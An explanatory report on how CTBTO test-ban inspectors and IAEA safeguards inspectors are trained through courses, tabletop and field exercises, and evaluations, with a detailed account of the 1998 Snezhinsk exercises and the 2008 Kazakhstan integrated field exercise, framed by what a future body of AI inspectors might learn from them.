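# Field exercises and training courses for international inspectors, and what AI verification could take from them

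## How international inspectors are prepared

Treaty organizations send international inspectors to check on the ground whether states are keeping an agreement. The best known work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power plants, fuel factories and laboratories to weapons. IAEA inspectors go out every week. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), also in Vienna, prepares people to search for traces of a secret nuclear explosion. It has yet to carry out a real inspection, but has been rehearsing for one for more than 25 years.

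That long rehearsal is also relevant to a newer problem, verifying agreements on artificial intelligence. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments lay the groundwork for an international body of AI inspectors. Its first recruits would also start without having carried out a real inspection.

### Why test-ban inspectors wait and IAEA inspectors work

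Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a state promises not to set off any nuclear explosion, whether to test a weapon or for another purpose. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, and 188 states have signed it, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The treaty will enter into force only 180 days after all of 44 named states have ratified it, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists the nine whose ratifications are missing: China, North Korea, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States.

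Until those nine ratify, no state can ask for an inspection. For now, a Preparatory Commission with a secretariat in Vienna, known as CTBTO, is getting the means of verification ready for the day the treaty takes effect. Its worldwide network of stations already picks up tremors, sound waves and radioactive traces. Robert Floyd, who heads CTBTO, says the network can detect explosions as small as 500 tonnes of TNT, about three percent of the Hiroshima yield (Floyd, in *Less testing was a choice*). But a distant station records only a signal. When Namibia agreed to host the next big exercise, CTBTO (2025) said that the final confirmation has to come from the ground.

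By comparison, the IAEA carries out safeguards every day to check that states do not use nuclear material and facilities for weapons. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, or about eight a day, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. By the middle of 2025, it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. Even these routine checks depend on access, though. The IAEA stopped all its field checks in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict there, and by June it had managed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA 2026).

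A new IAEA inspector goes on to real inspections after training, but a test-ban inspector might never carry one out, even if the treaty enters into force. Africanews reports that states have carried out fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 before. An earthquake that might have been a nuclear test could also prompt a request for an inspection, but inspectors still seem unlikely to do enough inspections to build up experience.

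### A test-ban inspection from request to departure

CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) specifies the timing of much of the inspection to the hour, and the exercises use the same limits.

An on-site inspection begins with a request from a state that has ratified the treaty and suspects that an explosion has taken place. The state must support its suspicion with data from the monitoring network, its own technical means, or both. It must also propose boundaries for the search area, which may cover up to 1,000 square kilometers because seismic data often give only a rough location. CTBTO's 2009 brochure *On-site inspections* compares this area to the size of Berlin. CTBTO's *On-site inspection* calls this a challenge inspection, meaning one made because another party suspects a violation, though the treaty does not use the term.

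An inspection needs approval from the Executive Council, which has 51 elected member states according to the International Group on Global Security's *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The state under suspicion gets 72 hours to explain itself. The council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and at least 30 members must vote in favor, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The state cannot refuse an approved inspection.

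The secretariat starts preparing as soon as the request meets the formal requirements, without waiting for the council to vote. The team has to reach the border within six days of the request, and if the council uses its full four days, only two are left. The schedule is tight because aftershocks die away day by day and some of the radioactive elements that would prove an explosion decay quickly. The team may have up to 40 people at any one time, except during drilling, and none of them may be a national of the requesting or the inspected state.

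On entry, the team leader hands over the mandate, the two sides brief each other and negotiate the inspection plan, and the hosts check the equipment. According to CTBTO's *Overview of an On-Site Inspection*, these steps and the journey to the inspection area take the first 36 hours. The team then has another 36 hours to set up its base of operations. The requesting state may send an observer if the host agrees.

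Much of the discussion concerns managed access, which means agreed limits on what inspectors may see, so that a host can show compliance without revealing its secrets. For example, the host may cover equipment or restrict entry to a site, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means.

In the initial period of the search, the team may observe and photograph the area from the air and on the ground, measure radiation, take samples and set out seismometers to detect aftershocks. This period ends 25 days after the council's vote, including travel time. If the council, the travelers and the people setting up the base all use their full time, five of the 25 days pass before the search starts. The team then sends the council a progress report, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all council members votes to stop it. If it continues, inspectors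 may also use slower methods of examining what is underground, such as ground-penetrating radar, gravity and magnetic mapping and active seismic surveys. The inspection can last 60 days from approval, and the council can grant up to 70 more. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a separate vote.

After the search, the team has 24 hours to review its preliminary findings with the host's representatives, who may comment and who countersign to show that they have taken note. The inspectors then leave, and the head of the secretariat turns the findings into a report. Inspectors who disagree may attach their own observations. The council judges whether the state broke the treaty.

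A geophysicist who knows radar well has perhaps half the skills an inspector needs. The rest are packing quickly, negotiating access, deciding where 40 people should look first in an area the size of a city, and recording facts in a form that a hostile government will countersign.

### Courses, exercises and evaluations

A course teaches a skill. In one four-day course in Vienna, the CTBTO trained 13 surrogate inspectors to write the reports that inspection team leaders have to produce. Surrogate inspectors are experts whom signatory states nominate to train and play the inspector's part while the treaty is not in force. An exercise tests people and procedures together under conditions close to real ones, and an evaluation is an assessment of the result.

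Exercises are easy to confuse with courses because they also train people. The aims listed in CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Exercises* are to test concepts and procedures, to give people practice and to test equipment. One exercise may serve all of these aims, which makes a poor result hard to interpret. If a team walks past a buried cable, the fault may lie with the searcher, the manual or the instrument. CTBTO's evaluators look for the cause by reading documents, observing the exercise, interviewing people and handing out questionnaires. Their stated purpose is to find gaps in operational capability, which means judging the whole system and need not include marking individual inspectors.

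Since 2006, the CTBTO has followed a plan in which these activities form a cycle. Staff develop a technique or procedure and try it on a small scale. Surrogate inspectors then train, and a series of increasingly complex exercises follows. Finally, an evaluation shows what to develop next.

The smallest type of exercise is the tabletop exercise, a rehearsal on paper or by discussion. Surrogate inspectors practice negotiation this way, and CTBTO's senior managers took part in their own tabletop exercises in 2022 and 2023 because they would also have to make decisions during an inspection. In a directed exercise, participants use one or a few techniques in the field without testing how they work together. In a 2007 exercise, for example, they measured radiation in the Chernobyl exclusion zone.

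A build-up exercise rehearses one phase of an inspection in preparation for a larger exercise. In 2019, CTBTO staff in Vienna rehearsed the launch phase under time pressure. They had to assemble a team, prepare tonnes of equipment for transport and deal with the authorities of an invented country, Bludor (CTBTO).

The largest kind of exercise is the integrated field exercise (IFE), CTBTO's full simulation of an inspection, including the techniques, logistics and negotiations. There have been three, in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014, and Namibia in October and November 2026. These simulations have not covered every technique, though. Summers and Bramnik's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)* compares the techniques available each time and shows that nobody drilled in 2008 or 2014, and that drilling existed only as a concept for Namibia.

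### The people in an exercise

Surrogate inspectors make up the inspection team. Another team plays the officials of the inspected state, which is an invented country. In 2008, CTBTO staff and outside experts played the government of "Arcania". Other players may represent the requesting state. An exercise also needs a scenario, and an external task force with invited experts from signatory states devised the one for Namibia, according to Summers and Bramnik. The control team steers the exercise while it runs, and the evaluation team judges it without playing a role.

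The Namibia exercise has about 250 participants. They include surrogate inspectors, national technical experts, CTBTO staff and external evaluators (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that a group of international experts wrote the scenario and placed physical clues and other objects in the landscape, none of them nuclear material (Chernenko, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*).

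Exercises vary in how much participants may decide for themselves. Sweeney (2013), in *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20*, describes two build-up exercises of 2012 that used "free play", in which participants make their own decisions and act on them. Free play still had limits. In the launch exercise, the organizers simulated the Executive Council's votes and fed in news about the inspected state. Such a planned intervention is called an "inject". Summers and Bramnik explain that the scenario writers for Namibia had to predict what the inspectors would do and prepare injects to speed them up, disturb them or redirect them.

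An inspection team left entirely alone might spend weeks in the wrong valley and never unpack half its instruments, which would waste a very large effort. But each time the control team steers the inspectors, the evidence that they could have found their own way becomes slightly weaker.

The other participants in an exercise need preparation too. The planners of the Namibia exercise scheduled separate training courses for host-country experts and for the teams that do not inspect. If the people playing the inspected state do not know what they may lawfully refuse, the exercise is easier for the inspectors than a real inspection would be.

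### Three ways to keep an inspector cadre

An inspector cadre is the group of trained people from which an organization draws its inspection teams. The IAEA keeps a permanent cadre of career inspectors on its staff. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states comply with the ban on chemical weapons, also employs its inspectors but limits how long they may serve, so it must keep replacing people it has trained.

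The CTBTO's inspectors are to be mainly experts on call. Under the treaty, states nominate people with relevant expertise, and the head of the secretariat may add staff members. Every state sees the list and can bar anyone on it from inspecting its territory. It can't do this after receiving notice of an inspection, so it can't stall by rejecting inspectors. The secretariat must train everyone on the list, and its head picks a team from it for each inspection. The list won't exist until the treaty is in force, so surrogate inspectors are used in the meantime.

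Each arrangement suits a different amount of work. Permanent staff make sense where inspections never stop, and the inspections themselves keep people in practice. Paying 40 or more specialists to wait for an event that may not come for ten years would be hard to defend. An expert on call stays current in seismology or radiation measurement through a regular job at home, and probably knows the newest instruments better than someone waiting in Vienna would. But that job gives no practice in inspecting, which has to come from courses and exercises. The expert also has to be free to leave for a possibly hostile country within days.

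CTBTO's arrangement is also mixed in that an international body runs the inspection while states supply most of the people. Chennery and colleagues sorted 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements by who does the inspecting. In agreements between two states, the parties almost always inspect each other (58 of 61 mechanisms). International institutions carry out only about a fifth of all the mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 challenge inspections. One plausible reason is that an accused state is more willing to admit an institution than its accuser. However, thirteen cases is a small sample, and the comparison does not cover how well the inspectors were prepared.

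## How the IAEA trains its safeguards inspectors

The IAEA had inspectors for years before it set up its Training Section in 1980 (IAEA Bulletin, 2001). Its safeguards staff had already grown from 8 people in 1957 to 282 in 1979 (Zahradnik, *The IAEA and its Safeguards System*, 2011).

### Early courses and the traineeship

Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American weapons laboratory in New Mexico, provided some of the first training. Physicists there had developed portable instruments for non-destructive assay, which measures nuclear material by its radiation without opening or damaging the item. The laboratory gave its first course to 20 participants in 1973, and IAEA inspectors began attending a year later, according to *50 years of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program at LANL*. Since 1980, every new inspector has had to spend two weeks there within their first year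 on the job (Summerscales (2026), *50th Anniversary of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program*).

The inspected states needed training too. Each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and much of an inspection consists of checking them, so careless bookkeeping makes the inspector's results harder to interpret. In 1979 the United States held its first international course for the people who keep these accounts, in Richland, Washington. About 500 people from 50 countries had completed it by 2015, according to Oak Ridge Today's *NNSA, IAEA hosting international nuclear material course at ORNL* (2015).

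In 1983 the IAEA added a traineeship for young graduates and junior professionals, mainly from states with little or no nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of plants from uranium mining to spent fuel. The traineeship lasts 10 months and combines workshops and mentoring with practice at nuclear facilities. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards training*, it is meant to qualify more people to work for the IAEA or their own national authority.

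The IAEA needs such a program because it recruits people who have already worked in the nuclear field, most of whom come from countries with a nuclear industry. In 2001, 38 percent of the inspectors in the divisions that carry out inspections came from developing countries. The traineeship is small. The 2024 class had eight members, from countries including Togo, Rwanda, Namibia and the Philippines, and ran for nine months. Since 1983 the program has trained 191 people from 75 states (IAEA), or between four and five a year. These totals don't show how many became inspectors.

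### What Iraq changed

The discovery of a secret nuclear weapons program in Iraq in 1991 exposed a gap in the safeguards system. Zahradnik, who worked in the training section, explained the gap with two maps of Iraq's Tuwaitha research site in slides from the introductory course for inspectors. The first map shows what Iraq had declared before 1991, including two reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory. On the second, buildings across the site have labels such as reprocessing, uranium metal production, laser enrichment research and theoretical weaponization.

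An inspector could have accounted for every gram of declared material at Tuwaitha and still missed the undeclared program nearby. Inspections concentrated on declared material, at agreed points in declared facilities, and the system assumed that a state had declared everything. Better technique would not have helped much, because the inspectors' task was to check what the state had declared.

Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's governing board responded by asking the agency to verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations, according to IAEA (2013). A declaration is correct if the listed material is where the state says it is, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Besides Iraq, the board was reacting to inconsistencies the agency had found in North Korea's first report on its nuclear material, as IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) recounts.

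At the end of 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2, a broad effort to strengthen safeguards. Inspectors started taking environmental samples in 1996. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to more places in states that accept it.

The Training Section started work on an "enhanced curriculum" at the time of Programme 93+2. Searching for undeclared activities called for a different skill from auditing, because the declaration doesn't list what inspectors are looking for. They must notice, for example, that a building has more cooling than its stated purpose requires, remember it, and work out what it might mean. The section added the new courses to the basic ones, so recruits still began with the accounts.

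### A recruit's first year

The recruits are experienced professionals. In 2001 the IAEA asked for a degree in a relevant subject and at least six years of relevant experience, or ten for the higher of two grades. The class of 2010 had 13 members. IAEA Bulletin's *Training the IAEA Inspectors* (2010) describes three of them: a physicist from Mexico's nuclear regulator, a Nigerian who had worked for British Nuclear Fuels, and an Indonesian safety engineer with 20 years of experience. Each knew part of the nuclear field well, though probably a different part from the others.

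All new inspectors first take the Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards, which is meant to bring them to a common level. It covers the fuel cycle, the legal agreements, the auditing of nuclear accounts, the use of seals and cameras, and basic measurement. The course grew from ten weeks in 2001 to three months in 2010 and six months, in ten modules, by 2025. Some of that growth may reflect a change in what counts as part of the course. In 2001 the inspection exercise at a reactor was a separate course that followed the introductory one, while in 2010 the introductory course ended with it. Classes have stayed small. Eleven new inspectors completed the course in the year to June 2025, and another eleven had started in March.

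The 2010 class took written and oral tests. One written question asked which of several statements about the Additional Protocol were correct. Such a question can test whether a recruit knows what the agency may ask for, but it reveals little about whether the recruit will ask for it when a plant manager says the key is missing.

Basic training also covers radiation protection. In a plant, inspectors leave watches and phones behind to avoid contaminating them, put on protective clothing and wear a dosimeter, which records the radiation they receive. They may then work for four to six hours with up to 15 kilograms of equipment, most of which they must carry by hand. The IAEA has also been asking member states to help it develop a basic module on ordinary industrial hazards.

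Recruits learn the standard measurements in Vienna, then spend two weeks at Los Alamos studying the physics behind them. They change the shielding or the rate at which radiation reaches the detector to find out where a method stops working. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes one class exercise in which the instructor hands over a small container and the group has to use a radiation detector to find out whether it holds plutonium.

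The course ends with a verification exercise in which trainees receive a list of items with declared contents, measure them and decide which declarations to accept. *Analysis of Historical Delta Values for IAEA/LANL NDA Training Courses* (Bonner, Geist and colleagues, 2009) describes the rule they use. Trainees take the average difference between measured and declared values in earlier measurements of similar material with the same method. They accept a declaration if the new measurement is within three times that average of the declared value. Otherwise the item remains unverified.

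The discrepancy the rule allows depends heavily on the instrument. One common type of detector measured uranium enrichment (the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235) with an average error of 3.47 percent, which gave a limit of about 10.5 percent. A can declared at 4 percent enrichment would pass with any reading from about 3.6 to 4.4 percent. For impure plutonium, the standard neutron counters had an average error of 10.71 percent. Three times that is 32 percent, so a can declared to hold a kilogram would pass with a reading of 680 grams. Bonner and colleagues recommend a more elaborate counter for such material.

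Trainees also learn that setting the limit too loose is a worse mistake than setting it too tight. When the limit is too tight, they reject honest declarations and have to measure again, but if they accept a false declaration because the limit is too loose, nobody has a reason to go back and check it.

In the comprehensive inspection exercise, recruits combine these skills at a working facility. In 2001 they did so at light-water reactors, the most common kind of power reactor. They learned how the plant and its accounts worked, then audited the records, verified fresh and spent fuel, applied seals and surveillance, and documented everything as in a normal inspection. The 2010 class finished at an operating power plant, and the IAEA held three of these exercises in the year to June 2025. Unlike in the CTBTO's field exercises, the plant, the fuel, the ledgers and much of the work are real,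 so a control team has less to invent.

After that, new inspectors go into the field alongside more experienced colleagues. Therese Renis, an inspector who taught part of the 2010 course, said it could not teach recruits everything and was meant to prepare them to start. According to the 2010 account, inspectors travel for up to 100 days a year. In 2021, about 280 inspectors spent more than 14,600 days in the field, an average of 52 days each.

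### Verifying a fuel store

Inspecting a spent fuel store at a power plant shows how the taught skills fit together. The steps below follow the order in Zahradnik's slides and the 2022 IAEA Bulletin's description of an inspector's day. The numbers are invented.

The work starts in an office. At the last inspection, the pond held 400 fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor. The plant's ledger shows that 60 more have since come out of the reactor and that workers have moved 40 into storage casks, so the pond should now hold 420. The inspectors compare the ledger with the plant's operating records and the state's reports to the IAEA. If the operating records show a refueling shutdown that is missing from the ledger, the inspectors can ask about it before they have seen any fuel.

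Next they count the assemblies from a bridge across the pond. One inspector identifies the assemblies through a special camera while a colleague checks each one against the declared list. The positions must match as well as the total of 420, because an assembly in the wrong position may mean that someone has moved fuel without recording it.

Inspectors also take measurements, because counting items would not distinguish fuel from a steel dummy of the same shape. Spent fuel gives off a faint Cherenkov glow in water, and inspectors use a viewing device to amplify it and recognize its pattern. This confirms that an object is spent fuel but does not show how much plutonium it contains. If an assembly is hard to see, they can ask the operator to move it. Fresh fuel does not glow, but they can measure its enrichment by lowering a small radiation detector into the tubes inside an assembly. They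 need not measure every item, because they use a statistical sampling plan to decide how many to choose.

Inspectors can't see the 40 assemblies in casks, so they rely on seals. The traditional seal is a metal cap that closes a loop of wire around the lid. To check it, inspectors examine the wire and the cask, cut the wire and take the seal to Vienna, where staff compare the markings inside it with the originals. Inspectors photograph a newer type of seal when they attach it, so a colleague can compare it with the photographs on site years later. If a seal is intact, nobody needs to open the cask and count the assemblies again.

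In the evening the team goes through the day's work with the plant's staff. The coordinating inspector then asks each colleague for a summary and gives everyone a part of the report to write.

Recruits also learn rules for how much diverted material safeguards must detect, and how soon. The IAEA measures this material in "significant quantities", the approximate amounts from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kilograms. The basic goal was to detect a diversion of plutonium still inside spent fuel within three months, because a state would need time to extract it and make a weapon. For separated plutonium, the goal was one month.

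### Learning to look for what is missing

Within a year or two, inspectors take further courses on measurement and on more complicated plants, such as those where uranium is processed as powder or gas, with no assemblies to count. The enhanced curriculum is for people who already have experience in the field. The 2001 IAEA Bulletin describes a version that began with a week-long seminar on how safeguards had changed since Iraq, followed by a course in environmental sampling.

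An inspector swipes a surface with a cotton cloth ten centimeters square, and a laboratory tests the dust for uranium and plutonium. The laboratory can detect less than a trillionth of a gram, so a speck carried on a sleeve from another plant could make an innocent state look guilty. Inspectors therefore swipe their own clothing first and work in pairs, so that the person who handles the dirty cloths never touches the clean equipment.

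Two courses then taught inspectors what to look for. One covered design information at research reactors, which a state might misuse, and the other covered "proliferation indicators", the visible signs of particular nuclear activities. In a course called Enhanced Observational Skills, inspectors used group exercises and a lot of audiovisual material to practice noticing and remembering buildings and equipment, and drawing inferences from anything that did not fit the declaration. Another course prepared them for complementary access visits under the Additional Protocol, for which a state may get only 24 hours' notice, or sometimes only two hours.

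Some of the new work was done at a desk, and inspectors trained for it with an introductory course on satellite imagery and a four-day workshop. In the workshop they practiced state evaluation, which combines a country's declarations, inspection results and other information into one assessment. Inspectors and analysts now do this in groups, so an inspector who noticed an odd building must be able to explain to a specialist in trade data why it matters.

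Observation is probably the hardest of these skills to test. An inspector who has studied Iraq in a seminar may still miss signs of a similar program while touring a plant. Instructors at Los Alamos can check trainees' answers because they know what is in the can. To test observation the same way, someone would have to plant evidence at a facility and see who found it, as the CTBTO's scenario writers do.

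### Who provides the reactors and the plutonium

The IAEA owns no power plant where recruits could practice. In the year to June 2025, it ran 47 different courses for its safeguards staff, some more than once, for a total of 78 sessions. It held 34 of these outside Vienna, mostly at nuclear facilities in member states. The IAEA acknowledges that these courses rely heavily on the states for buildings and people. More than 60 of the tasks that states have taken on under their support programs for the agency concern training.

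Los Alamos is the most important of these hosts. It has trained over 1,000 IAEA inspectors and offers training that is hard to find elsewhere. Trainees measure real plutonium, as well as uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched, with instruments their teachers may have developed. Marc Ruch, who directs the program, told Summerscales that a class can start at 8:30 and finish at 5:00 without hours of security checks. While the detectors collect data, trainees talk about problems they have had in the field, and the laboratory's researchers learn what needs fixing.

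To stay ahead of industry, Ruch is also trying to obtain samples of advanced fuels such as TRISO, tiny particles of enriched uranium in a tough coating, so that inspectors can train on them before they encounter them in a plant. He would also like to add a highly portable type of radiation detector that the IAEA has expressed interest in. A host that develops instruments has an advantage here over a training section, which would otherwise learn of a new fuel when an inspector returned with questions about it.

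But as *Developing a virtual reality research reactor in support of safeguards education and training* explains, practice facilities are becoming scarcer, safety and security rules restrict access to them, and arranging access takes a lot of work. The Belgian nuclear research center SCK CEN has responded with virtual-reality tools, which Rossa (2025), in *Virtual reality tools for education and training*, presents as an alternative to in-person practical sessions. One project under the Belgian and German support programs is a course for IAEA and other inspectors on sampling plans. According to *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, users can see how the plan changes with the chance of selecting an item and the chance of recognizing a problem with it.

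Virtual reality headsets seem useful for teaching inspectors about sampling. A class can repeat an inspection many times in an afternoon, which no reactor operator would allow at a real plant, and see how often a small sample fails to reveal that an item is missing. Headsets are less likely to teach someone to read a faint signal from a real detector at the end of a six-hour shift in protective clothing.

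### Criticism and evidence of results

The IAEA has faced its sharpest criticism over inspections in Iraq, and it introduced the enhanced curriculum partly in response. Outsiders have said much less about the training itself. When the nuclear deal with Iran was about to give inspectors more work, WMRA (2015) reported from the Los Alamos course that both sides might pressure the agency or even individual inspectors. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert, said that some Americans did not trust the IAEA and that Iranians thought it was biased against them. He and Olli Heinonen, a former inspector, still thought the agency could oversee the deal.

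The arrangement at Los Alamos could feed the suspicion Lewis described, though he was talking about politics rather than training. The IAEA sends every recruit to a weapons laboratory belonging to one of its most powerful members. It generally justifies using such hosts on practical grounds, because inspectors need facilities to practice in and member states have them. That is reasonable, but it leaves the IAEA dependent on its hosts, and a state that wanted to make trouble could withdraw a training site more easily than it could refuse an inspection.

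It is harder to establish whether the training works. By 2001 the Training Section had adopted a method from the nuclear power industry called the Systematic Approach to Training. Staff first identify what a job requires, then build the training around it and evaluate the results. The section claimed in an article that this method let it demonstrate that inspectors had attained every required competence. In 2025 the IAEA still described evaluation as an integral part of the training cycle, but its account of that year's training gives the number of courses and graduates, with no pass rates, test scores or measure of how graduates performed later. No independent evaluation of the inspector training appears to be public.

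The measurement errors from Los Alamos are the closest thing to a published record of trainees' performance. Bonner and colleagues used data from five years of courses to report how far trainees' results differed from the declared values for each method. An earlier paper, *NDA (nondestructive assay) training for new IAEA inspectors at Los Alamos* (1987), also gave results from inspectors' measurement exercises.

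These errors come from both the instrument and the person, so a high figure does not necessarily mean poor training. In the plutonium counts, for example, pure material and the more precise of two methods of analysis gave an average error of 2.59 percent, about a quarter of the figure for impure material. The results are also used to set the limit for later classes, so if one group measures carelessly, its errors raise the average and the next group may accept readings that are further from the truth. For real inspections, the IAEA calculates its limits from field measurements for each method and material at each facility.

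## The first test-ban rehearsals and Kazakhstan, 1998 to 2008

IAEA recruits train at Los Alamos by measuring real plutonium, and their instructors know what each container holds. Test-ban inspectors have no equivalent exercise, because nobody can set off a nuclear explosion for practice. The organizers of the first rehearsals had to invent evidence on paper or make do with old test sites, a real earthquake and the contaminated ground around Chernobyl.

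### Two searches on paper

The United States first ran a simulation alone, according to Nautilus Institute (2015). Then, from 19 to 24 October 1998, American and Russian specialists met in Snezhinsk, Russia, for two tabletop exercises. In each, one side wrote the scenario and played the inspected state while the other inspected. The specialists covered only the first 25 days of an inspection and mostly ignored logistics, because they wanted to see how a team decides where to look next.

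The Russian scenario involved a magnitude 4.0 tremor in swampy forest, which the inspected state said came from blasting at an open-cast mine. The American team picked five suspicious places from the map and put two or three seismometers at each, but none of them was the right place. On the third and fourth days the instruments registered 84 events, but only one showed up at more than one station, and much of the rest was local noise such as heavy machinery. The Americans then ignored events that only one station had picked up. Eventually they noticed a cluster of events in one part of the area, moved about 15 sensors there and located the explosion to within 400 meters.

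The Russian team searched a desert valley in the American scenario. It set out all 30 of its seismometers at once, in a grid with four kilometers between stations, and recorded aftershocks almost immediately. But the stations were too far apart to pinpoint the aftershocks or their depth, and the team kept extending the grid instead of moving more sensors to the suspicious spot. It confirmed a nuclear explosion on day 21 by finding argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from such an explosion hit calcium in the rock. The scenario also included a nuclear reactor just outside the area as a false lead, but the Russians never looked into it.

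Both teams found the explosion, and the evaluators, two from each country, saw advantages and drawbacks in both strategies. The American team seems to have relied a good deal on habit. It concentrated on mines and remote areas, as at its own test site in the Nevada desert, and neglected places that could only be reached by dirt roads through the forest. Members of both teams knew well what a nuclear test looks like, and the evaluators doubted that a team drawn from many countries would have that knowledge.

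A tabletop exercise makes some of the work too easy. Nobody in Snezhinsk took a sample, and the Americans thought the Russians could not have set out instruments so quickly in a real inspection. But pooling the results was hard even in the exercise. The organizers expected it to be a huge task in a real inspection, because groups of 10 to 20 people would come back to camp every day with observations that everyone else needed to know about.

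The two sides also read the treaty differently. The Americans wanted to spread the 12 hours allowed for the initial overflight across several days, while the evaluators thought the negotiators had meant a single flight soon after arrival. The same argument came up in Kazakhstan ten years later.

### From single techniques to a working camp

The CTBTO held its first field experiment in 1999 at Semipalatinsk, the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, to test visual observation and seismic techniques. In 2000, its seismologists recorded aftershocks from an earthquake south of Vienna. In 2002 the organization returned to Semipalatinsk to simulate the techniques of the initial inspection period, and in 2004 it refined its aftershock monitoring in Slovakia (CTBTO).

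In 2001 the Bush administration decided to boycott the discussions on inspections and stop paying for them, according to Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections*. The work thereby lost one of the countries with the most experience of nuclear testing. Wang Jun, a CTBTO official who had led the inspection team in Kazakhstan, told delegates in 2009 that technical work on inspections had clearly fallen off after the Americans left.

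Three directed exercises followed, each with a different purpose. At Semipalatinsk in 2005, participants tried out the written procedures for searching from the ground and the air. They checked whether the instruments were accurate, reliable and easy to use, and considered how to divide a team into sub-teams. At Slunj, Croatia, in 2006, participants practiced setting up and running a base of operations. They also used a few search techniques, mainly so that they would have missions to control and data to combine at the base.

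The 2007 exercise at Chernobyl was the first to use a self-contained field laboratory. Malcolm Cooper, an Australian radiation expert who took part, told the CTBTO that it was also the first to cover the whole process from taking a sample in the field to analyzing it in the laboratory, with a record of who handled it along the way.

The 2006 strategic plan turned this kind of progression into the CTBTO's cycle of development, training, exercises and evaluation. The CTBTO uses directed exercises to get a technique ready for testing together with others, so that inspectors don't have to try out new equipment, such as a radar set, during a full inspection.

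The main training before the first full exercise was a two-week course in October 2007 on a military shooting range in Hungary. About 60 people attended, most of whom were due to go to Kazakhstan. The CTBTO ran five courses in parallel, one for each sub-team, so that people could get to know their equipment and one another. Then everyone joined a three-day exercise. The Hungarian hosts set off small explosions to imitate aftershocks, and the seismic sub-team worked out where they had happened and how large they were. This was one of the few parts of the preparation where the organizers could check answers against known facts. The organizers also planned a tabletop exercise for March 2008 and a special course for team leaders.

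### The case against Arcania

In the scenario for Integrated Field Exercise 2008 (IFE08), the monitoring network recorded a magnitude 4 event on 22 August 2008 in the northeast of Arcania, a fictional landlocked country of about 35 million people that had tested nuclear weapons until 1989. Arcania said the event was an earthquake and placed it some 20 kilometers from the location calculated by analysts in Vienna. Its neighbor and rival, Fiducia, did not believe this and requested an inspection, which the Executive Council approved on 27 August (CTBTO). Fiducia supported its request with reports of military activity near the old test site and of cesium-137, a radioactive substance that nuclear explosions produce (Johnson, *Despatch from the CTBT On-site Inspection in Arcania*, 2008).

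The organizers marked out an area of 25 by 40 kilometers at Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union had carried out 456 nuclear tests. About 30 of the old boreholes lay inside this area. Craters and derelict buildings were everywhere, and the inspectors had to pick out anything recent among them.

Rebecca Johnson, who ran a disarmament institute in London and attended as an observer, counted 185 people at the camp, about 50 of them Kazakh support staff. She and the CTBTO's report from the start of the exercise both give the number of inspectors as 39, while Arms Control Today gives 40. The CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 (IFE08)* gives 49 but adds that no more than 40 were in the field at once, as the treaty requires. Some inspectors probably replaced others during the exercise. Only five people played Arcania.

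The CTBTO had never done anything similar. It spent about $6 million on the exercise, not counting contributions from the European Union and equipment from eight states, and shipped about 50 tonnes of equipment. Tibor Tóth, then its head, later said that the exercise had taken three years to prepare and had occupied about a third of the staff for six months.

### Delays before the search

The inspectors met the Arcanians on 1 September in Almaty, which stood in for Arcania's capital, Utopium. John Walker, a British arms control expert, led the Arcanian side. He accepted the inspection but declared a no-fly zone, a zone with limits on flying, and several areas with restricted access. His delegation also argued that the treaty allowed only one overflight. Arcania refused to admit Fiducia's observer.

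After 21 hours on a train and a long bus ride, both sides reached the camp on the evening of 3 September. An Arcanian equipment specialist started checking the containers in the dark and kept finding broken seals. The inspectors replied that many had broken after the containers reached the host country, but he insisted on comparing everything with the specifications. The packing lists did not match the equipment lists either, so the Arcanians demanded tests before the instruments went into the field, as the treaty allows.

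Rain, gales and freezing nights then grounded the helicopter for two days, so the inspectors got their first overview of the area from Russian vans. They were still able to install some seismometers in the rain.

The organizers cut the inspection from the 60 days the treaty allows to 23, and the team worked in the field on 17 of them. Nobody could spend more than six hours a day in the inspection area because of the old contamination. This gave each inspector at most 102 hours there, including time spent driving across steppe with almost no roads.

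### The order of the search

In the initial period, the inspectors used methods that cover large areas. They looked for anything unusual from vans and later from the helicopter, and took over 400 photographs. The Arcanians reviewed these too, and occasionally insisted on removing one from the log. Meanwhile, the seismic sub-team set out 27 small groups of sensors and two single stations to listen for aftershocks. Wang told Arms Control Today that the network covered 80 to 90 percent of the area. It had a good, unplanned test on 10 and 11 September, when it detected and located several small blasts that local people had apparently set off at the edge of the area with a few kilograms of dynamite.

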